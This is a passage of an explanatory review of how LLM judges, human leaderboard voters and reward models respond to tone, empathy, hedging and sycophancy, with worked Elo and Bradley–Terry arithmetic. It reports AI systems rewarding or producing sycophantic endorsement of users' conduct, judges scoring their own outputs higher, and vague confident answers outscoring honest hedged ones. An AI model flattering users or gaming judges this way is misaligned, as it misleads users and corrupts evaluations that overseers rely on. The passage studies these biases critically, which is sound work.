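Some disagreement about empathy comes from criteria that combine several qualities. In *EmplifAI*, "general empathy" covers how warmly and supportively a reply acknowledges and validates the patient's feelings. A reply can acknowledge a feeling without offering help, offer help without mentioning the feeling, or do both and still tell users they acted badly.

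Suppose a user writes: "I was scared that my boyfriend was cheating, so I read his messages. He found out and he's furious. Was that wrong?" One reply is warm but critical: "Being that scared sounds exhausting, and I can see why you wanted to be sure. But it was wrong to read his messages, and you owe him an apology. I can help you work out what to say." Another is warm and endorses what the user did: "Being that scared sounds exhausting, and you had every right to look. I can help you explain that to him."

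Both replies acknowledge the fear and both offer support. A careful judge might give them these scores out of 5:

| Criterion | Warm and critical | Warm and endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| "The reply acknowledges the user's feelings." | 5 | 5 |
| "The reply makes the user feel validated." | 2 to 4 | 5 |
| "The reply tells the user that they acted rightly." | 1 | 5 |

The second criterion causes the problem because "validated" is ambiguous. A judge that takes it to refer to feelings will give the critical reply a high score, while one that takes it to include conduct will give a low score. A "validation" metric may therefore count warm but critical replies as validating, or penalise them for honesty. Ranking models by this criterion could favour those that tell users what they want to hear, even if the judge applies it perfectly.

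Human experts do not always separate acknowledgement from endorsement either. In one of the rating schemes that Kumar and colleagues used, experts judged whether a reply would make the other person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Their answers overlapped so much that most of the questions added little information. In conversations where nobody asks whether they did wrong, acknowledgement and endorsement probably tend to occur together, so raters using this scheme have little reason to distinguish them.

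This also makes the scores in *EmplifAI* harder to interpret. The crowdworkers may have marked down the reply that pointed out a patient's mistake because it ignored the patient's stress, or because they disliked the criticism. Gemini was clearly wrong to give it full marks for empathy only in the first case. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking its judge separate questions about emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

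### Does warmth raise scores for accuracy or safety?

A halo effect is hard to detect from ordinary ratings. When a judge scores the same replies high on both empathy and accuracy, one score may be influencing the other, but capable models may also write replies that are both kind and correct. A test has to add warmth to a reply while keeping the medical content fixed, then ask a judge to score the content. There seem to be no such experiments in computer-science preprints, though the medical literature may have one. The direction and size of any halo effect from empathetic wording therefore remain unknown.

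The closest design is that of Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*. They took 163 messages from patients who had had prostate cancer surgery, together with their doctors' replies, and had language models edit the replies to sound more empathetic. To check that the medical content survived, another step split each version into separate facts and left out expressions of sympathy. From "I'm sorry you're worried. Your PSA is 4.2", for example, it keeps only the result of the blood test. Two measures then compare the versions:

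Fact-recall = (facts in the original that the edited reply still supports) / (facts in the original)

Fact-precision = (facts in the edited reply that the original supports) / (facts in the edited reply)

If the original contains ten facts and the edited reply keeps eight of them and adds two new ones, both measures are 80%. The check was needed because the first editing prompt sometimes produced inaccurate or speculative statements, so Luo and colleagues had to add explicit restrictions. Adding empathy can therefore change the medical quality of a reply as well as its tone. But Luo and colleagues did not ask a judge to score the two versions for correctness, so their experiment cannot show a halo effect.

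Their material could be used to run the missing test. A researcher would select edited replies for which both measures are 100%, have doctors confirm that the advice is unchanged, and put the same medical error into a copy of each version. This gives four replies: correct and plain, correct and warm, wrong and plain, wrong and warm. Suppose a judge scores the correct replies 4.5 (plain) and 4.6 (warm) for accuracy, and the wrong ones 2.0 (plain) and 3.0 (warm). Warmth would then add only 0.1 points for correct advice but a full point for wrong advice, so a test that used only correct replies would miss most of warmth's effect on accuracy scores.

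The indirect evidence is mixed. In Lukassen and colleagues' mathematics and science tests, emotional tone lowered the judges' accuracy ratings almost as much as their helpfulness ratings, so any halo effect there was negative. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) concludes that judges often confuse surface features with substance. That would allow a positive halo effect, but the review does not single out warmth.

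*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared halo effects in language models and people scoring essays. It measured how strongly a rater's scores for different qualities of an essay still correlate after accounting for how good the essay is. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the language models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No language model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible human rater on either set. These values depend heavily on how the scale is calibrated, and essays differ from medical advice, but the results give no reason to assume that language models are more prone to halo effects than people. Some researchers still have judges score each criterion separately to avoid these effects, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does.

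### What an overall score hides

Separate scores are useful even if no halo exists, because one overall score can hide changes that matter to vulnerable users. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, many users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model went five times through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six dimensions and combined them into a weighted overall score.

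The last column shows how much each dimension contributed to the change in the overall score, apart from rounding.

| Dimension | Weight | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.83 | +0.02 |
| Reliability | 15% | 8.93 | 8.67 | −0.04 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 0.00 |
| Crisis detection | 30% | 8.41 | 9.20 | +0.24 |
| Advice safety | 20% | 9.70 | 9.28 | −0.08 |
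| Boundary safety | 10% | 9.91 | 9.89 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 100% | 9.07 | 9.20 | +0.13 |

The three models' overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.582), but crisis detection improved (p = 0.001) and advice safety declined (p < 0.001). GPT-5-mini recognised danger more often and was also more willing to give advice that only professionals should give under the scoring rules. The overall score depends on how the evaluator weighs these two changes. If advice safety counted for 30% and crisis detection for 20%, both models would score 9.20.

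Averages over a whole conversation also hide differences. In a scenario with a 17-year-old who has a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection but scored only 3.6 in the second and third turns, when the teenager was first disclosing this history. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8.

A halo effect, in which a judge carries one general impression over to every dimension, would have moved all the scores in the same direction. This judge raised scores for crisis detection but lowered them for advice safety. With detailed rules for each dimension, a judge can apparently score at least these two separately.

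The conclusion that empathy did not change is less secure. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 for empathy, with a median of 9. In *EmplifAI*, when the judge's scores were this close to the top of the scale, they did not reflect differences that people noticed. Keeman and Keeman collected no human ratings for comparison. The product they used to score the replies came from the first author's company and had not yet been independently validated against experts. The users may have noticed a real difference in warmth that the judge could not measure.

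### The choice of judge on MindEval

Changing the judge can change a model's score by more than the gap between two strong models. In the MindEval benchmark, a language model holds ten-turn support sessions with 50 simulated patients, and a judge gives each session a combined score from 1 to 5 for empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models take the test and also judge themselves and one another.

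| Model tested | Judge: Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.90 | 4.49 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70 | 4.29 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.26 | 3.38 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 1.74 |

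GPT-5.2 received 4.51 from Llama and 3.39 from Claude, a difference of 1.12 points. No judge scored GPT-5.2 and Gemini more than 0.14 points apart. A published MindEval score therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was the judge. The rankings varied much less. Four judges ranked all five models in the same order, and the fifth, Qwen, differed only in placing Claude third.

The judges differ in more than general strictness. Claude gave its own sessions 0.41 points more than the average of the five judges, and gave every other model 0.54 to 0.74 points less. Without its own scores, Claude would still come first, because Llama, GPT-5.2 and Gemini also preferred it, but its lead over GPT-5.2 would shrink from 0.50 points to 0.26.

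A judge might favour its own sessions because their wording matches what it treats as empathetic, or because it applies the same clinical standards it followed as a counsellor. The combined score cannot distinguish these explanations. Zhu and colleagues also measured each judge against the panel average, not against clinicians, so their estimates would not show a preference that all five judges share, such as one for warm wording.

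An evaluator also cannot measure a judge's strictness once and correct for it everywhere, because it can differ between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, but one of the harshest on MindEval.

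## Effects on benchmark scores and leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks models by how often their answers win, so even a weak tone bias can change the order when models differ in tone. The best data on tone in a large leaderboard come from human voters rather than LLM judges, and those voters tend to favour cheerful answers.

### From a tone term to a rank

Suppose two models give equally good answers, one of them always sounds cheerful, and the judge gives cheerfulness a weight g of 0.2 in the Bradley–Terry formula. The cheerful model then wins sigmoid(0.2), or 55%, of comparisons. Leaderboards usually convert such results into Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For a win probability p, the lead is

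400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) = 400 × g / ln(10) ≈ 174g

so a weight of 0.2 is worth about 35 points. That can matter near the top. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points on Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard based on the votes of people who use Scale's chat application.

With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of a 50% win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so the cheerful model's 55% win rate would appear on a leaderboard as a statistically significant lead.

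Some of the effects in controlled experiments are larger. With GPT-4o's weight of about −0.6 for hedges in EMBER, a model that hedged every answer would lose 104 rating points. Apologies raised the win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo, which would add 108 rating points starting from an even split. But few models use one tone all the time. If the cheerful model used that tone in only a quarter of its answers, it would win 51.25% of comparisons and gain about 9 rating points.

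The advantage a model gets from its tone also depends on the tone of the other models. If all of them are equally cheerful, the effects of tone cancel and the ranking reflects quality alone. On a benchmark that compares every model with one neutral baseline, shared cheerfulness raises all the win rates but doesn't change the models' order. The order changes when one model's tone differs from that of its rivals.

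### Tone in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Its team analysed the effect of tone on these votes in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). People made all the judgements, and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, only labelled the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation. The labels ran on a five-step scale from very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic or encouraging). Gemini was instructed to ignore the user's messages and how happy or sad the subject was.

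Chen and colleagues then added the tone labels and the number of emojis to the regression that produces Arena's ranking. They fitted this expanded regression both with and without answer length and formatting.

| Feature | Coefficient, with length and formatting | Coefficient, tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.029 | +0.042 |
| Positive | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
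| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Answer length | +0.238 | |

Voters favoured positive answers over neutral and negative ones, while emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Adding length and formatting cut the coefficient for very positive answers by about a third, which suggests that cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. The coefficient for length was about eight times as large.

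If each label counts as 1 when it applies, the gap of 0.088 between very positive and neutral in the last column means that a very positive answer has a 52% chance of beating a neutral one, an advantage of about 15 Elo points. The true effect per answer could be larger if the labels were rescaled to make their coefficients comparable, as the features in Arena's earlier work on style were.

The raw win rates show a much wider gap. Each row gives how often answers in that tone beat answers in the other tones.

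| Tone | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | |

A 64% win rate against neutral answers would be worth 98 Elo points, but neither figure is adjusted for which models wrote the answers. Newer models on Arena seemed more expressive than older ones, so some of the wins probably came from newer models being better.

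Very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me". A vote for a harsh answer to such a prompt is not a sign of bias, because the user asked to be insulted.

When the regression controlled for length, formatting, tone and emojis together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped noticeably in the ranking. Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Tone alone doesn't explain these changes, because length and formatting also affected the ranking.

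The Llama model is an extreme case of a distinct tone. The version on Arena was not the one that Meta released publicly in April 2025. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had answered and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two answers to each. They report a "strength" for each trait, which works out as the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed more of the trait minus the share in which it showed less. The Arena version had a strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm, so it must have been more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. It was also more verbose (0.97) and used more bold and italic text (0.96). Its high rank was therefore weak evidence of how voters would like the model that people could download.

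### What style control can and cannot separate

Arena introduced this kind of correction in 2024, for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call the method style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the formula to the votes. The fit estimates each model's strength, which is constant across its answers, and the weight that voters give to each style feature. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone. For length, the style term is the difference between the two answers' token counts (tokens are the word pieces that models process) divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

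The correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models in the 2024 ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The regression can estimate the weight of a style only because models vary their style from one answer to the next. If every model always wrote in a single tone, no number of votes could show whether a cheerful model won because of its tone or its ability. Even with variation, a model may sound more cheerful when its answer is better, and the estimated effect of tone then includes the effect of the better content.

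In a hypothetical example, voters care only about whether an answer solves their problem, and a solution beats a failure 73% of the time. Model A solves 80% of problems and model B solves 50%, independently of each other. Both sound cheerful when they succeed and neutral when they fail. A wins 57% of comparisons, a deserved lead of about 48 Elo points. But a regression with a term for cheerfulness fits these votes perfectly by giving cheerfulness a weight of 1 and both models the same strength, so controlling for tone would erase a real difference in quality.

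Some of the penalty for neutral and negative tones in Arena's data may be a penalty for refusing to help. A model that declines a request probably sounds neutral or slightly negative. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that an answer's win rate on Arena was 31 points lower when it refused the request, with length held constant.

Scale AI's leaderboard has a similar problem with loading time. It controls for loading time, length and formatting, but not for tone. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale suggests that they take the delay as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before replying from second place to seventh. But on hard prompts, Claude models with extended reasoning beat the same models without it, so some slow answers may have won because they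 were better. In that case, the control would penalise reasoning that helped.

Controlling for tone can also remove too little of its effect. If Gemini mislabels some cheerful answers as neutral, the regression will usually underestimate the effect of tone and leave some of it in the models' estimated strengths. Only an experiment that randomly assigned tones to otherwise identical answers would avoid both errors. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang planned randomised trials for length and formatting, and Chen and colleagues also describe their analysis as observational.

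Arena's standard ranking probably still does not control for tone. Chen and colleagues said in 2025 that they would soon add the control to every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for July 2025 to October 2026 does not mention it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations whose style data cover only formatting and token counts. In May 2026 Arena added the same kind of regression term for two other biases, voters' preference for the answer on the left and the advantage of models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the conversation.

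### Voters compared with LLM judges

Arena's voters favoured positive answers over neutral ones, while the LLM judges in CALM's test and its replication tended to mark down even cheerful solutions to mathematics and science problems. But the questions differed as well as the judges. According to LMArena, mathematics made up only 7% of recent Arena prompts, and voters might also mark down cheerful solutions to mathematics problems.

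*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferences of people and GPT-4 Turbo on about 5,200 pairs of answers from Arena. GPT-4 Turbo also rated each answer on properties such as friendliness and empathy, and the study estimated how much each property raised an answer's chance of winning. In chat and discussions of values, people's three favourite properties included friendliness, while GPT-4 Turbo's were the absence of severe errors, rich information and the absence of moderate errors. On knowledge questions and everyday tasks, showing empathy was among GPT-4 Turbo's three least preferred properties. These results fit the contrast between human voters and LLM judges, but only 121 of the prompts expressed feelings, so the estimates for empathy rest on few examples.

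The other comparison found less disagreement. Findeis and colleagues compared labels from experts, other human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo on MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs. All of them favoured longer, more structured and more formal answers, GPT-4 Turbo most strongly. The strength of its preference for formality was 0.17, against 0.10 to 0.13 for people. Outside the five traits with the largest gaps, people and GPT-4 Turbo differed by at most 0.06. A gap of that size is small for length, but it could reverse a preference for tone, because the strength for tone is often below 0.10.

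Developers often validate LLM judges against Arena. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores answers to difficult Arena prompts. On 20 leading models, its agreement with Arena's ranking was 89.1%, compared with 81.2% for the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, another judge-based benchmark. If Arena voters reward cheerfulness, a judge that ignored it would lose agreement wherever tone decided the vote. Choosing the judge with the highest agreement would therefore favour judges that reward the same tone as voters do.

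A benchmark's rankings can also agree closely with Arena's even when its judge and Arena's voters have opposite tone preferences. If voters give cheerfulness a weight of +0.2 and the judge gives it −0.2, a cheerful model gains 35 Elo points on Arena and loses 35 on the benchmark. The two rankings would then disagree about whether it beats a neutral model only if the models' real strengths are within 35 points of each other. Among 20 models that span several hundred points, most pairs would still be in the same order, so a developer has to test tone directly to learn how a judge treats it.

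### Tone in judge-based benchmarks

No judge-based benchmark seems to publish its ranking with and without a control for tone or hedging, so it is unknown how many places models gain or lose because of them. Existing work concentrates on length and formatting. AlpacaEval, for example, has a version that controls for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 and warns that such biases can distort rankings, but the style it measures is Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

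Scores on these benchmarks can change when a model adapts to the judge. Li, Zhou and colleagues used instructions or training to shift models' answers towards the properties the judge preferred, and in other runs shifted them towards those it preferred least. Scores changed by up to 31.94 points out of 100 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by up to 0.59 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. These figures combine the effects of all the properties, which included correctness and clarity as well as friendliness, so tone may account for little of the change.

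Operators of a judge-based benchmark could measure the effect of tone more convincingly than Arena's can, because they could have the judge score neutral rewrites of the same answers. On Arena, each vote comes from a visitor who has already read one version.

### The cost of accurate hedging

Human voters seem to penalise expressed uncertainty, at least slightly. In 10,000 English conversations from Arena in 2024, Findeis and colleagues found a strength of −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty, +0.10 for making more confident statements and +0.11 for being more factually correct. These figures don't establish that voters value confidence as much as accuracy, because Gemini labelled all three traits and confident answers may also be correct more often. "Limitations" also covers statements such as "I can't open links", which voters may dislike because the model did not do what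 they asked.

A strength of −0.05 could average out a larger effect in the pairs where hedging differs. If one answer is noticeably more hedged in a quarter of all pairs, −0.05 means that the more hedged answer wins 40% of those pairs and loses 60%. If the difference appears in half of all pairs, the more hedged answer wins 45% of them.

The preference for definitive replies also varies with the people and the questions. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers and still found that definitive, unqualified replies raised the win rate by 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial subjects, asserting definite opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points. In Community Alignment, another collection of value-laden conversations, making the recommendation depend on the user's circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point.

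Style can most easily change which model wins when the models are similar in strength. Liu (2026) used 11 style features, including scores for hedging and flattery, to predict 98,000 Arena votes. Ranking answers by these features placed a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser 65.6% of the time. This fell to 58.5% when the two models' overall win rates were within five points of each other, but ranking by the win rates themselves achieved only 53% in those cases. Length and formatting accounted for most of the features' predictive power, and flattery had no significant effect.

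For a model that states its uncertainty accurately, the loss in a judge-based ranking could be much larger. Take two models that make exactly the same claims. On 70% of questions both are sure and answer plainly. On the other 30% the evidence makes their claim only 70% likely, so the careful model hedges and the other does not. Suppose the judge has the correct answers and behaves as GPT-4o-mini did in PolyJudge-Uncertain, where it chose the plain version of a correct answer 1,276 times out of 1,280 and usually declared a tie between wrong answers. Counting a tie as half a win, the careful model's results are:

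| Questions | Share of all questions | Careful model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer plainly | 70% | 50% |
| One hedges, shared claim correct | 21% | 0.2% |
| One hedges, shared claim wrong | 9% | 47% |
| All | 100% | 39% |

The careful model ends up 76 Elo points behind an equally accurate model that doesn't hedge. If the judge penalized hedges as weakly as GPT-4o did in EMBER (a weight of −0.6 on every hedged answer), the careful model would win 46% of comparisons and trail by 30 points. If GPT-4o-mini scored each answer separately instead, the two models would score almost the same, because that judge hardly ever rejected a correct hedged answer when scoring it alone.

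## How reward models learn tone from preference labels

A judge's tone bias can lower a model's rank on a leaderboard. If developers also use the judge to label training data, the bias can become part of the reward used to train the next model. The bias may even grow when the reward model is trained, because the reward model has to convert many choices between two answers into a single score for each answer.

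### From labels to reward

Developers fit a reward model to pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It reads each answer together with the prompt and outputs a reward, r, which takes the place of the answer's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training minimises this loss over all pairs:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher reward. Each training step therefore adjusts the reward model to give slightly more reward to features that distinguish chosen answers and slightly less to features that distinguish rejected ones. Training doesn't specify which features to use. If chosen answers sound confident more often than rejected ones, the model will learn to reward confident wording, unless other features it has learned already account for the choices.

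Suppose the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula is r = q + wz, where q is quality, z is the tone cue, and w is the reward model's tone coefficient. When only the chosen answer has the cue, a training step raises w in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the reward model already assigned to that choice. When only the rejected answer has the cue, the step lowers w by the same rule. Training settles when these increases and decreases cancel out.

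A reward model can learn to reward a tone even if no labeller cared about it. If cheerful answers happen to be correct more often and the model cannot check correctness, cheerfulness helps it predict the labels, so it learns to score cheerful answers higher.

Collecting more labels doesn't help if many labellers share the same leaning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change what paid raters prefer. They propose a way to test this but have no data yet. Suppose half of the labels come from raters who choose the more comforting of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and the other half from strained raters who choose it 60% of the time. The reward model learns the average of 55%, which corresponds to a coefficient of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. More labels would only make the estimate of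 0.2 more precise. The same arithmetic applies to any shared preference, including that of a single LLM judge that labels the whole dataset.

### How a tie-breaker becomes a penalty

The results from PolyJudge-Uncertain can serve as an illustration, although nobody seems to have trained a reward model on them. GPT-4o-mini chose the plain answer over an equally correct hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and declared a tie in the other four. Suppose a developer counts the four ties as wins for the hedged answer and fits a tone coefficient to these pairs alone. Quality cancels out, so the fit only has to match the share of wins:

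sigmoid(w) = 1276/1280, so w = ln(1276/4) ≈ 5.8

If the developer instead drops the ties, as datasets of chosen and rejected answers often require, no finite value of w fits best, so w keeps growing until training stops.

GPT-4o-mini preferred answers without hedges consistently rather than strongly, but the fit does not separate consistency from strength, so its coefficient of 5.8 does not show a strong preference. Training on the judge's probabilities would preserve the strength of the preference if those probabilities were accurate. If a judge gives the plain answer a 55% chance every time, training on the probabilities produces a coefficient of 0.2, while training only on the winners produces one with no upper limit. However, training on probabilities also passes on the effects of cues too weak to change a verdict.

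The harm the coefficient does depends on the size of the reward for correctness. GPT-4o-mini chose a hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one in 1,277 of 1,280 pairs. To match that, the reward for correctness must exceed the reward for plain wording by ln(1277/3), or about 6.1, so the reward for correctness is about 11.8. With these rewards for correctness and plain wording, the reward model reproduces both sets of verdicts. Plain wording then earns 49% as much reward as correctness.

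This causes no trouble as long as every answer is either right or wrong. But suppose a question has ten parts, each worth a tenth of the 11.8. A hedged answer with all ten parts right gets a reward of 11.8, while a plain answer with only six right gets 12.9, of which 7.1 is for quality and 5.8 is for wording. GPT-4o-mini might well have chosen the hedged answer, but the training pairs contain no partly correct answers from which the reward model could learn this.

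The size of the effect depends heavily on which pairs the developer includes. PolyJudge-Uncertain also has 1,280 pairs of wrong answers, and GPT-4o-mini called most of them ties. If the developer adds these pairs and counts every tie as half a win for each answer, the tone coefficient falls to about 1.2 and the reward for being correct falls to about 7.4. A plain answer then needs at least nine of the ten parts right to beat a hedged answer with all ten right.

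No choice of pairs removes the problem entirely. A pairwise judge can compare quality first and use tone only to break ties. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it has to include the preference for plain wording in every score. Among equally good answers, the plain one must get a higher reward than the hedged one. If reward rises smoothly with quality, a hedged answer that is only slightly better than a plain one will still get a lower reward. A smaller bonus for plain wording reduces the range of quality differences where this happens but cannot eliminate it. The argument does not depend on the simple formula above, so it also holds for a large neural network that gives tone a different weight in each context.

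A reward model trained on a judge's pairwise verdicts could therefore learn to penalise hedges even if the judge does not penalise them when scoring responses one at a time.

### Five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, June 2025) is the most detailed attempt to trace stylistic preferences from training labels to rewards. It studies length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In the experiment, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again. The experiment compares the two rewrites, so a general preference for rewritten text should not favour either.

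Each feature had 100 questions. The sycophancy questions express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The rewriting prompt instructed GPT-4o to be more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. The rewrites combine endorsement with milder agreeable wording, so they do not test empathy by itself.

Four reward models scored the answers. All of them had learned from the Skywork collection, a public set of preference data that combines several sources. Three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) compared the same pairs, and three people labelled each pair. The study reports two measures:

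skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of the human majority

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models to reduce each feature's influence. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original answer as the chosen one. Each retraining run used 500 to 1,000 such pairs, plus some examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon. The table shows the resulting changes for reward models in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

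| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Change in skew after retraining | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
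| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Before retraining, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. Retraining lowered this to 32.5% and halved the average gap between the models' skew and people's, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness, and it may have risen for structure and sycophancy. The added pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, which trains the reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it, and the models had no excess preference for structure or sycophancy to correct.

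In the sycophancy comparisons, the reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, while the prompted LLM judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. So the LLM judges' bias against emotional wording in mathematics and science does not extend to agreeable wording in discussions of opinions. Labels from these judges would probably teach a reward model to favour agreement more than the Skywork labels did.

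The human labels for sycophancy are a weak standard, though. The study gives each pair an agreement score of 1 if all three annotators made the same choice and two thirds if one dissented, leaving out ties and fully split votes. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%, and the annotators averaged 74.1%. They seem to have had no shared view of which agreeable answers were better, so a reward model could hardly have matched their majority closely. This mostly explains the reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy.

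### Tracing the features to the training labels

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward models could therefore have learned from the labels to favour both features.

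Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data. Some of this exaggeration may arise because skew counts only which reward is higher, not by how much. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a feature that wins 54.4% of otherwise equal pairs has a coefficient of only 0.18, but a reward model with exactly that coefficient would prefer the answer with the feature in every otherwise identical pair. A reward model that has accurately learned a weak human preference can therefore appear to have an extreme one. This matters more when a developer uses the reward model only to pick winners than when the developer uses the reward as a number, because a lead of 0.18 is then still small.

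The training labels do not explain the bias equally well for every feature. Length, sycophancy and vagueness each correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with people's choices in the experiment. The labels therefore do not obviously explain why the reward models favored vague answers so much more than people did.

### Vague answers and hedged answers

A preference for vague answers can be consistent with the finding that judges mark down hedges. People often call both vague and hedged answers evasive, but the vague answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* need not contain any hedges. The rewriting prompt called for an overview that sounds comprehensive and touches on many aspects without detailing any of them. One example states plainly and confidently that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". The more specific version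 says that exercise reduces visceral fat and thereby lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

A single preference for answers that sound confident could produce both results, because hedging a specific claim makes an answer sound less sure, while replacing it with a broad claim does not. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that vague statements are harder to prove false, so labellers may penalise them less. If a reward model penalises hedging and favours vagueness, "The drug may lower blood pressure by about 10 points" could score lower than "The drug supports heart health", although the first is more useful and more honest about the evidence.

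The vagueness result may also reflect judgment error rather than bias, since leaving out detail makes an answer worse. Formatting could contribute too. In the study's example of a failure, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose, and the reward models strongly favoured structure. Three of the researchers set the human standard for this feature, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. They agreed well (85.7%, which means they were unanimous about 57% of the time), but they knew what the study was about.

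### When a model writes the labels

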